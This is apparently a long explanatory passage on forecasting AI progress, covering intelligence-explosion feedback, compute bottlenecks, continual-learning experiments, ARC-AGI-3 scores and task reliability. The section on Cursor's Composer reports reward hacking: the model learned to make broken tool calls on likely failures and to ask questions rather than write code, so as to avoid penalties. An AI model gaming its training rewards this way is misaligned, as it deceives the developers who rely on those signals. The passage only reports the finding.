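There is also a limit on how quickly one AI system can produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each cycle of this loop eventually takes almost no time, however much each cycle achieves. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the fifth doubling would have to take 2.8 months, but a large training run can take three months or more. Even if cycles can't get shorter than some fixed length, growth could still be faster than any exponential, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Companies might also shorten the cycles by improving one model repeatedly after pretraining, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

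### What researchers know about *r*

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The basic measurement, *r*, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency triples in a year while research input grows 2.5-fold, *r* is log 3 divided by log 2.5, or about 1.2.

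Both rates are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small pretraining runs to tenfold a year when they include every stage of development. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, these estimates give values of *r* from 0.44, far below the threshold, to 2.5, far above it.

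More careful estimates have the same problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. They measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields and most of what companies keep secret.

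Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value could be lower or higher. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. The transformer, for instance, helps a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. The studies also measured gains in training efficiency, and it is unclear whether these enlarge an automated workforce as much as equal gains in the efficiency of running models.

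Chan and colleagues calculate from the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates that progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, if *r* held steady and nothing else got in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, even though people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. In the standard growth model, as Ord describes it, the exponent is at most 1. With an exponent of 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months.

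Counting researchers also ignores how good they are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers the hardware can run, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

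Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. It occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. By the arithmetic in the table, even with *r* at its central estimate of 1.07, progress would run into the limits of software long before it became ten times as fast.

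These models mostly describe what happens once AI can do all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, already sustains itself. It would if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the increase is roughly 9%, and that figure has been rising.

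### Could scarce computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. In a software-only explosion, the number of automated researchers multiplies while the hardware for experiments stays the same, so each researcher can run fewer experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for this.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing count equally in research. If σ is 0.5, an infinite number of researchers on the same hardware would only double the amount of research. If σ is 2, 10,000 times as many researchers would do about 2,550 times as much. Fixed hardware puts a ceiling on the amount of research only if σ is below 1.

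In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer σ from AI companies' purchases. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If a company responds by buying far more computing per employee, it can probably substitute one for the other. Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible.

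Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models of the time, rather than just computing power. These experiments became more expensive even as computing got cheaper, because the models grew so much. The same data gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

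The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The size of the ratio would not matter if it were constant, but when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, researchers can hardly know that it was constant across four companies for a decade.

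Researchers can predict some results at large scale from very small runs, and AI may get better at this. According to a summary of Eth and Davidson's paper, more efficient software has reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so the same hardware could run them faster and faster. Whitfill and Wu reply that greater efficiency reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest training run in the same proportion. If a company keeps using its whole budget for the largest model it can train, it can't run any more experiments at that scale than before. Forethought's discussion describes designs, such as the transformer, that show their benefits only in large runs. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might test such an idea, see little benefit and drop it.

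This is close to Erdil's reason for doubting the software-only route. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that fitting something like ten years of progress into six months this way would require AI to use a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data far more efficiently. The loop would also have to keep going for many orders of magnitude before it stops. Erdil thinks this could happen but that the evidence is too weak for much confidence, and puts the chance at 10–20% within three years.

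The arithmetic of *r* supports some of this caution. Making ten years of progress in six months requires a twentyfold speed-up. To reach that speed, efficiency has to rise about 36,000-fold if *r* is 1.4, and 64 million-fold if *r* is 1.2. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear quickly once automated research speeds up. He may be right, but he assumes that the speed-up has already begun.

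Patel has some evidence against Erdil's worry, at least on data. In the November 2026 replies to critics, Patel described a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers do this work without experts from other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. However, the study covers only pretraining and provides little evidence about the data that would teach a model to be a good video editor.

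### Many copies that pool what they learn

Patel's 2025 forecast relied on the broadly deployed intelligence explosion, which doesn't need AI to do AI research. Patel credits Millidge with suggesting how copies of a model could pool their lessons. Each copy would have the same core reasoning ability plus knowledge of its own job, and from time to time the company would train the central model on the lessons from all of them.

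A thousand copies that work for one week gather 1,000 weeks of experience, or about 19 years. If they work around the clock instead of 40 hours a week, they gather 168,000 hours, which a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 84 years to match.

Much of this experience would be repetitive, so Patel predicts diminishing returns and suspects that the gains will follow a power law in the number of copies. Nobody has measured the exponent. If it were 0.28, the Chinchilla formula's exponent for data, the first thousand copies would cut errors by a factor of about 7, and the next 999,000 would together cut them by another factor of 7. Each further halving of the errors would take about 12 times as many copies.

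With returns like these, pooling produces a big jump when the copies first start to learn, but progress doesn't keep accelerating by itself. Better models would have to attract so much more work that the extra experience outweighed the diminishing returns. In the illustration, doubling the total experience cuts errors by 18%, and that cut would have to more than double the work customers hand over. This could happen once or twice, for instance when a model becomes reliable enough for firms to stop checking its work, but it is hard to see it happening ten times in a row.

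The jump may also be spread over years. Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which companies are still improving. If early continual learning is similarly weak, the first deployed copies will yield much less than 19 years of useful experience a week.

Patel's other limit is imitation. The top three companies keep changing places, perhaps because they hire each other's staff, hear rumours or reverse-engineer each other's products. People had expected earlier advantages, such as more users or better synthetic data, to give one company a lasting lead. This is a good argument against one company dominating the market, but not against rapid progress in general. Under the same power law, if three rivals split the experience equally, each one's errors would be only about 36% higher than if one company had it all. Imitation could even speed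 up progress by giving every company's customers the new ability.

### Workers that money can buy

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill discuss feedback loops in which AI could improve things other than software. The widest of these loops runs through the whole economy.

Growth that speeds itself up has a precedent in human population. Ord recounts the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. That last step stopped holding in modern times, when families no longer had more children as they grew richer. An economy today can't use its profits to increase its population the way it can use them to buy more machines.

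AI that could do a person's whole job would restore the link. Suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 in chips and power and produces $100,000 a year, and its owner reinvests half of that. The reinvested money buys another worker, so the workforce doubles every year. That is far faster than any economy has grown, but the growth rate is constant. It rises if some of the AI workers do research that makes later ones cheaper. If the cost falls to $25,000, the same money buys two more workers, and the workforce triples every year.

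Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth to come this way. Cunningham and colleagues show that it could work even if the software-only route fails. In their model, growth accelerates when the combined strength of the feedback loops through software, chips and data exceeds 1. If AI can do all AI research and *r* is 0.7, the software loop fades by itself, but growth accelerates if money from AI's output adds another 0.4 by paying for computing and data, which brings the total to 1.1. This route is slower than the software-only one because factories and power stations take years to build, while new software can go into use almost at once.

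A small version of this loop is already running inside AI companies. In the August interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that computing capacity costs roughly $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from one megawatt. Anthropic had just become profitable, so it could fund more of its expansion from its own sales.

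The main objection is that an economy needs many different kinds of work, so the kinds that AI cannot speed up limit total output. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these kinds of work "weak links". By the 1/(1 − *s*) formula from Patel's case for a slow start, making half of all work instantaneous only doubles output, because the other half takes as long as before.

The limit is looser the more people can rearrange the work. The formula assumes a product needs a fixed amount of every task, but in practice, a drug company with unlimited computer simulation might get by with fewer laboratory tests. Tadepalli's model of AI research, which works almost exactly like Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, allows some substitution.

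| Share of tasks automated | Maximum output with fixed proportions | Maximum output with Tadepalli's substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

Tadepalli's figure for substitution is for tasks in AI research, so the last column may not hold for a hospital or a building site.

Both columns give a ceiling for a given share of automation, and the ceiling rises as the share does. If the part that needs people halves every year, even the stricter ceiling doubles every year. If that part gets stuck at 10%, output rises tenfold and then stops growing explosively. So weak links rule out explosive growth only if some of them stay hard to automate for a long time. Work that depends on on-the-job learning might, if Patel's premise is right, and so might work that the law requires a human to do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility,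 in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but not much better at most paid work.

### Does the chance of AGI fall after 2030?

In his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel used the phrase "this decade or bust" to describe the expectation that AGI will become less likely in any given year once training compute can no longer grow fourfold a year. He expected chips, power and money to run short by about 2030. Most progress would then have to come from software, where the easy improvements would also be gone.

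A simple model shows how much the yearly chance of AGI might fall if computing growth slows. It assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive during each further tenfold increase in effective computing, meaning hardware multiplied by software efficiency. Fourfold yearly growth in hardware adds 0.60 factors of ten a year, and threefold growth in software efficiency adds 0.48, for a total of 1.08. If hardware growth drops to 1.3-fold a year and software continues as before, the total is 0.59, so the yearly chance falls by a bit less than half. If software growth also drops, to 1.5-fold, the total is 0.29 and the chance falls by almost three quarters.

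The claim is therefore strongest if software progress depends on growing hardware, but that dependence would also prevent a software-only explosion. If researchers can keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips, there is less reason to expect a bust after 2030. Patel's 2025 position was consistent because it didn't rely on a software-only explosion. Patel's November 2026 forecast fits less well with a steep fall after 2030. Patel now expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and if it can do that in 2029, it could probably do it in 2033.

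Spending plans partly support the premise about hardware. Dylan Patel estimated investment in AI infrastructure at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028, growth of about 40% a year. Cheaper chips will add to that, but not enough for computing to grow fourfold. The leading companies can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share, but OpenAI and Anthropic were already getting about a third of the new computing in 2026, so their share can at most triple. The slowdown will probably be gradual, since these companies also forecast spending trillions of dollars a year toward the end of the decade. If AI earns enough to pay for that, the funding could last well past 2030.

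### Does an early bottleneck make the later jump larger?

The forecast of slow gains followed by rapid ones suggests that progress builds up behind a bottleneck and is then released. Cunningham and colleagues use a formula for two parts of an algorithm, and the same formula can represent two abilities a job needs. If the abilities have strengths *A*₁ and *A*₂, the overall result *A* satisfies 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

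Let *A*₁ be general skill and *A*₂ be learning on the job, and suppose *A*₂ is stuck at 1. If researchers raise learning to match skill when skill has reached 10, the result rises from 0.91 to 5, a factor of 5.5. If they only manage this once skill has reached 100, the result rises from 0.99 to 50, a factor of about 50. A longer delay makes the jump larger, but the result would also have been 50 if learning had kept up with skill all along. The jump only recovers the progress that the bottleneck had held back, unless the new ability also starts one of the loops described above.

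The jump is much smaller if the job also needs a third ability, such as judgment, with a strength of 2. Raising learning from 1 to 100 then takes the result from 0.66 to 1.92, so output only about triples. Greenblatt's view that models have several weaknesses and Patel's own prediction that more missing pieces would turn up both suggest this smaller jump, followed by others as researchers deal with each weakness in turn.

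Patel gives another reason to expect a late surge, one that doesn't depend on a bottleneck. In office work, the best people produce a very large part of the value, and a weak performer may produce almost none. AI that matches an average worker on tests will therefore seem disappointing in use. The last step, from good to as good as the best, could be worth more than all the earlier ones. Top human experts are scarce, but companies could run as many copies of a model at that level as their hardware allowed.

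The size of the jump also depends on how many chips are in place when it comes. If AI disappoints for years, investors may stop paying for data centres, leaving less hardware to run the improved models. In 2026 investors were still paying for data centres, partly because AI had become very profitable in programming even though it couldn't learn on the job.

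## Experiments on learning from experience and from little data

An AI system can keep what it learns after training either as text it rereads later or as changes to its weights. Researchers have tried both, and each method tends to damage something the system already knew or could do.

### Learning by keeping notes

An agent can learn from experience without any change to its weights by keeping notes. After each task, the agent writes down what it learned. Before the next one, the harness (the software that runs the model and manages its files and tools) copies those notes into the context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

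Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that a model's notes help at first but become faulty as it keeps updating them. They tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without notes. The model saw the correct solution to each puzzle and rewrote its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the damage.

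They repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. The comparison with no notes is a bit unfair, because they had chosen puzzles the model had solved without notes, but that can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

The model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, or wrote rules that fitted only the examples it had just seen. Patel had seen a similar problem in Claude Code, whose summaries left out the reason for a change.

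More capable models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control of their own notes for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, 80% at its best and 68% at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and finished at 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and finished at 48%. The drops from the peak overstate the decline, because any noisy series falls after its highest point. Even so, two of the four models finished below their scores without notes, one finished level, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished higher.

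Agents did better when they rewrote less. Those that could keep, delete or condense the full record of each puzzle mostly kept it, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. Full records are manageable for a few hundred puzzles, but they would pile up quickly in a job, since a worker takes in about 4 million words a year at Patel's rate.

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) tested note-keeping on tasks closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one role. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a chip team needs to know which bug fixes in a newer processor design matter for its older one. The agent lists the fixes, uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the result for security, and writes up the faults for customers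 who own an even older chip. The weights stay fixed, but agents keep their notes and saved procedures from one task to the next.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2% of assignments with one try at each. In a separate run, where agents got a second try and a hint about which part of the work had failed, it passed 47.7% and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points. None of them used GPT-6, which came out in September 2026.

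It is hard to tell how much of this is learning. An assignment has about 27 checklist items on average, and an agent fails if it misses any of them. If it got each item right 98% of the time, independently, it would pass only 58% of assignments even with nothing to learn. Any improvement on the second run could also come from the hint or from having another attempt. The CLE Team describes the control that would separate these effects, in which the same agent runs again with its notes wiped before each task.

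Opus 5's results give a rough indication of whether earlier work made later work much easier. In the run with two tries, the model passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks, and then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth assignments it reached. If earlier work helped that much, these rates should climb, and they don't clearly do so. However, later assignments have longer checklists, which would lower the rates, and the tasks in which an agent gets that far are probably the easier ones, which would raise them.

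The choice of harness mattered more than the hint. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two harnesses that work with many companies' models. With two tries, the models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. This gives some support to Greenblatt's view that missing product engineering is part of the problem.

### Changing the weights

Changing a model's weights could in principle teach it skills that written notes can't convey, such as an editor's feel for timing, and uses no space in the context window.

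In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and its own graded answers, and let it run itself. The model worked out why it was failing and edited the weights directly, without the usual training procedure. It tried its edits on practice problems and submitted only those that worked. One such edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only went up. In a second experiment, the model restored a damaged copy of itself, which could solve almost nothing, to more than 80% of its original accuracy on image tasks.

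In one family of models, only the largest succeeded, while the smaller ones either made no edit or broke themselves. If that pattern holds, the leading companies' much larger models may be better at editing themselves. But Liu's model had graded answers to work from, which a podcast editor mostly lacks.

Test-time training, an older method, briefly trains the model on the few examples in a question before it answers, and normally discards the changes afterwards. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the method changed the foundation's yearly contests, in which systems must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5% on the first set of puzzles. In 2025, an NVIDIA team won with 24% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion weights. General-purpose models have since passed both scores without training on the specific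 question. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. This shows that a model can do the same job by reasoning within a session. It doesn't show that test-time training is a poor method, because GPT-6.2 is surely far larger than the contest entry.

S&P Global (2026) described a newer version, TTT-E2E, as a possibly more viable path toward continual learning. The model keeps training on a long text as it reads, storing the content in some of its weights instead of looking back at every earlier word. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 3 billion weights. They used long texts as well as ordinary transformers did when predicting the next word, and ran 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens, but they were worse at recalling exact details. The model also starts afresh with each text, so it retains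 nothing from earlier ones.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to make lasting changes to a model. In their method, SEAL, a model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it and trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that leads to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone and 32.7% without training. But when the researchers gave the model one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing a single piece of study material also took 30 to 45 seconds, because each test required training a model.

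The obvious way to reduce forgetting is to let some weights change less than others. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google proposed a model whose parts update at different rates. Some change every few words and others only after a long stretch of text, so that new material doesn't immediately overwrite old knowledge. Their experimental model, Hope, predicted text better than transformers of the same size, but they tested this at around a billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

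Companies use simpler defences in the meantime. Besides mixing in old examples, they can freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights beside it, which is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The frozen weights keep what the model knew, but the extra weights can make only small changes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

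### Products that learn from their users

The programming tool Cursor is the clearest example of a product whose weights keep changing. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its Composer model on what its users do. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it. Each cycle takes only about five hours, which helps avoid the problem Millidge described with learning from attempts made by an outdated version of the model.

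The gains were small. In a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to cheat. The company had been discarding attempts with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking questions instead of writing code. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

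Composer meets part of the definition of continual learning, because it improves from use and the improvement lasts. But every user gets the same new weights. If a programmer corrects Composer on Monday, it won't have learned how that team works by Tuesday, and a lesson affects the new weights only if it shows up across billions of tokens. This shared training is an early, weak form of Patel's idea of many copies pooling what they learn. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

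Other companies have promised learning that is specific to one customer. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises business AI that "learns on the job" and treats every task, failure and correction as a lesson. The company announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, the start-up Trajectory describes a product that records an agent's interactions and turns them into rewards for training. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports that Microsoft announced updates on November 17 for the "continuous improvement" of agents. These descriptions come from sellers and investors, and unlike Cursor's figures, they don't show how much an agent improves with use.

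Patel's own podcast offers an example of a simpler approach. A paid advertisement that Patel ran in September 2026 describes how his team uses Grok Bot, an agent that reads a file of his preferences, suggests edits to rough cuts and proposes clips for him to review. The podcast still has human editors, but according to the advertisement, the agent saves them from sorting through hours of footage. Finding clips is one of the jobs at which Patel rated models five out of ten in 2025, and the improvement since then came with the use of a written file.

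### Learning an unfamiliar game

Learning on the job also depends on how much a learner gets from each attempt. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with 135 small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made later levels build on what earlier ones teach.

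The score compares the number of moves a model makes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above the human score. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so the length of the model's reasoning between moves doesn't affect the score.

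ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, ten on each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, so those who got stuck don't lower the baseline.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
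|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100% |

Many other models remained far behind. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 6% in October.

Part of the jump came from better memory within a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. It scored up to 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and 96.7% there with its extra reasoning switched off. So a model that had understood a game could still lose much of that understanding when it had only its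 own notes, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. Preserving the hidden reasoning fixed this without any change to the weights.

With OpenAI's harness, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could win. The best models now learn these games from fewer attempts than people do, which would have seemed very unlikely given the arguments made in 2025.

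These systems use a lot of computing, as Greenblatt had warned that efficient learners might. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game. But the price of a given level of ability usually falls quickly.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to the newer models. The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-3 warned that a company could train a model on many imitation games. ARC Prize keeps the test games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones, so a model can't just memorise them. But practice on thousands of similar games would presumably still help.

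Most of the games take a person only a few minutes, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. In late November 2026, Patel still said that how quickly people master new video games was one of the key differences between them and AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, although it may well hold for commercial games that take dozens of hours. Erdil doesn't expect it to hold for long. In a debate that Patel hosted three days later, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the following year.

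### Learning from less text

A model that learns a game quickly draws on what it learned in pretraining, which still takes trillions of words. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how Patel and Han took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a scrape of the whole web and filters it much more carefully.

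Patel and Han then measured how much computing each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44. Measured together, they came to about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so they must partly overlap.

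The study's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected for leading models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text lowers its performance a lot, whereas a large model can absorb more of it. New designs probably matter more in large runs, because many of them were invented to stop such runs from breaking down. The study also left out synthetic text, which Patel later credited with part of the progress.

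The result still supports *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which had relied on experience in the field. It also supports the forecast of slow gains to some extent, because six years of new designs made learning less than four times more efficient in these tests. That is slow progress toward a learner that needs tens of thousands of times less text.

Other researchers have tried to narrow the data gap. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, not far from the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person takes in by age 18. Making the model larger and repeating the text eventually made the results worse, because the model memorised the text. They got better results by pulling the weights toward zero about 30 times more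 strongly than usual, which discourages memorising, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

Extrapolating to unlimited model size, they estimate that the combination could match the standard method with 5.17 times less text. In a separate test on mathematical text with an already pretrained model, the saving was 17.5-fold. If the 5.17-fold saving carried over in full to a leading model, a 60,000-fold gap would shrink to about 12,000-fold. That would help a company running out of text, but the model would still need far more data than a human learner.

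The same experiment gives some reason for optimism about later progress. Most of the gain came from well-known techniques. Developers had little reason to push them this far while text was plentiful, but now they do, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text.

### How reinforcement learning improves with computing

Ord's estimate that another large advance would need a million times more reinforcement learning came from a few points on company graphs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran controlled experiments instead, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that a model's success rate on a fixed set of problems follows an S-shaped curve:

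success rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computing used so far, and *C*ₘ is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*ₘ yields 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times yields 99%. The slope on this curve depends on how far a run has gone, whereas Ord assumed a constant slope.

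Some choices of method raised the ceiling, while many only changed how fast a model approached it. A method that looked better in a short run could have a lower ceiling and do worse in a long one. For the best method, the researchers could predict the result of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its early part.

This makes reinforcement learning look more like ordinary engineering than Ord's figures suggested, since a company can compare methods using little compute and then scale up the one with the highest ceiling. But the curve describes only one kind of problem, mostly in mathematics. It doesn't show whether practice on these problems also makes a model better at other things, which matters more for the forecast. The experiments were also small by company standards. A data centre with xAI's 200,000 chips could supply 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour.

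### Six months in a job

All of these experiments were shorter than a new employee's first six months, which amount to about 1,000 hours of full-time work with the same colleagues, customers and systems. Opus 5 worked for about 59 hours on the Continual Learning Exam, an average of half an hour per task, and never did more than five assignments in one role.

Short-term gains are a poor guide to long-term ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, set in a simulated science laboratory, an agent's notes were most useful after about 20 steps and then got worse through step 100, sometimes until the agent would have done better without them. An experiment that stopped at step 20 would have looked successful. Conversely, an agent that learned only a little each week but kept all of it could look unimpressive in a two-day test and still be valuable by the end of the year.

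In most of the experiments, the system also received feedback on how well it had done. Liu's model had graded answers, and the agents in the Continual Learning Exam received pass-or-fail results. Employees learn much of their work without grades, as when Patel's editors noticed what the audience liked. The feedback from Cursor's users comes closest to this, but Cursor needed billions of tokens of it for each small improvement.

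Schulman said that when a new model comes out, users are amazed and think it is AGI, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb to them. He expected each new model to catch up with people in some areas, and said it was hard to predict how many more times this cycle would repeat.

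## Tests of how long a task AI can finish reliably

Reliability is the last of the three proposed bottlenecks. An employer cares how many tasks a worker gets wrong over months in a job, as well as how fast the worker learns. Reliability is easier to test than learning on the job, because researchers can give an agent tasks of different lengths and count how often it finishes them.

### How small errors add up

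At 99% accuracy per step, an agent's chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it halves with every further 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps at which the chance of success falls to half | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

On a 100-step job, the agent in the first row needs constant supervision, while the one in the second might be worth using unsupervised. Their scores on a benchmark of single steps would differ by less than one point. Progress could therefore seem slow and then fast even if error rates fell steadily, because an agent becomes useful only when it is as reliable as an employer needs. But jobs vary in length and employers vary in how much failure they can tolerate, so agents would become useful for different jobs over a period of years, and the economy as a whole would change more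 smoothly.

### Ord's half-life model

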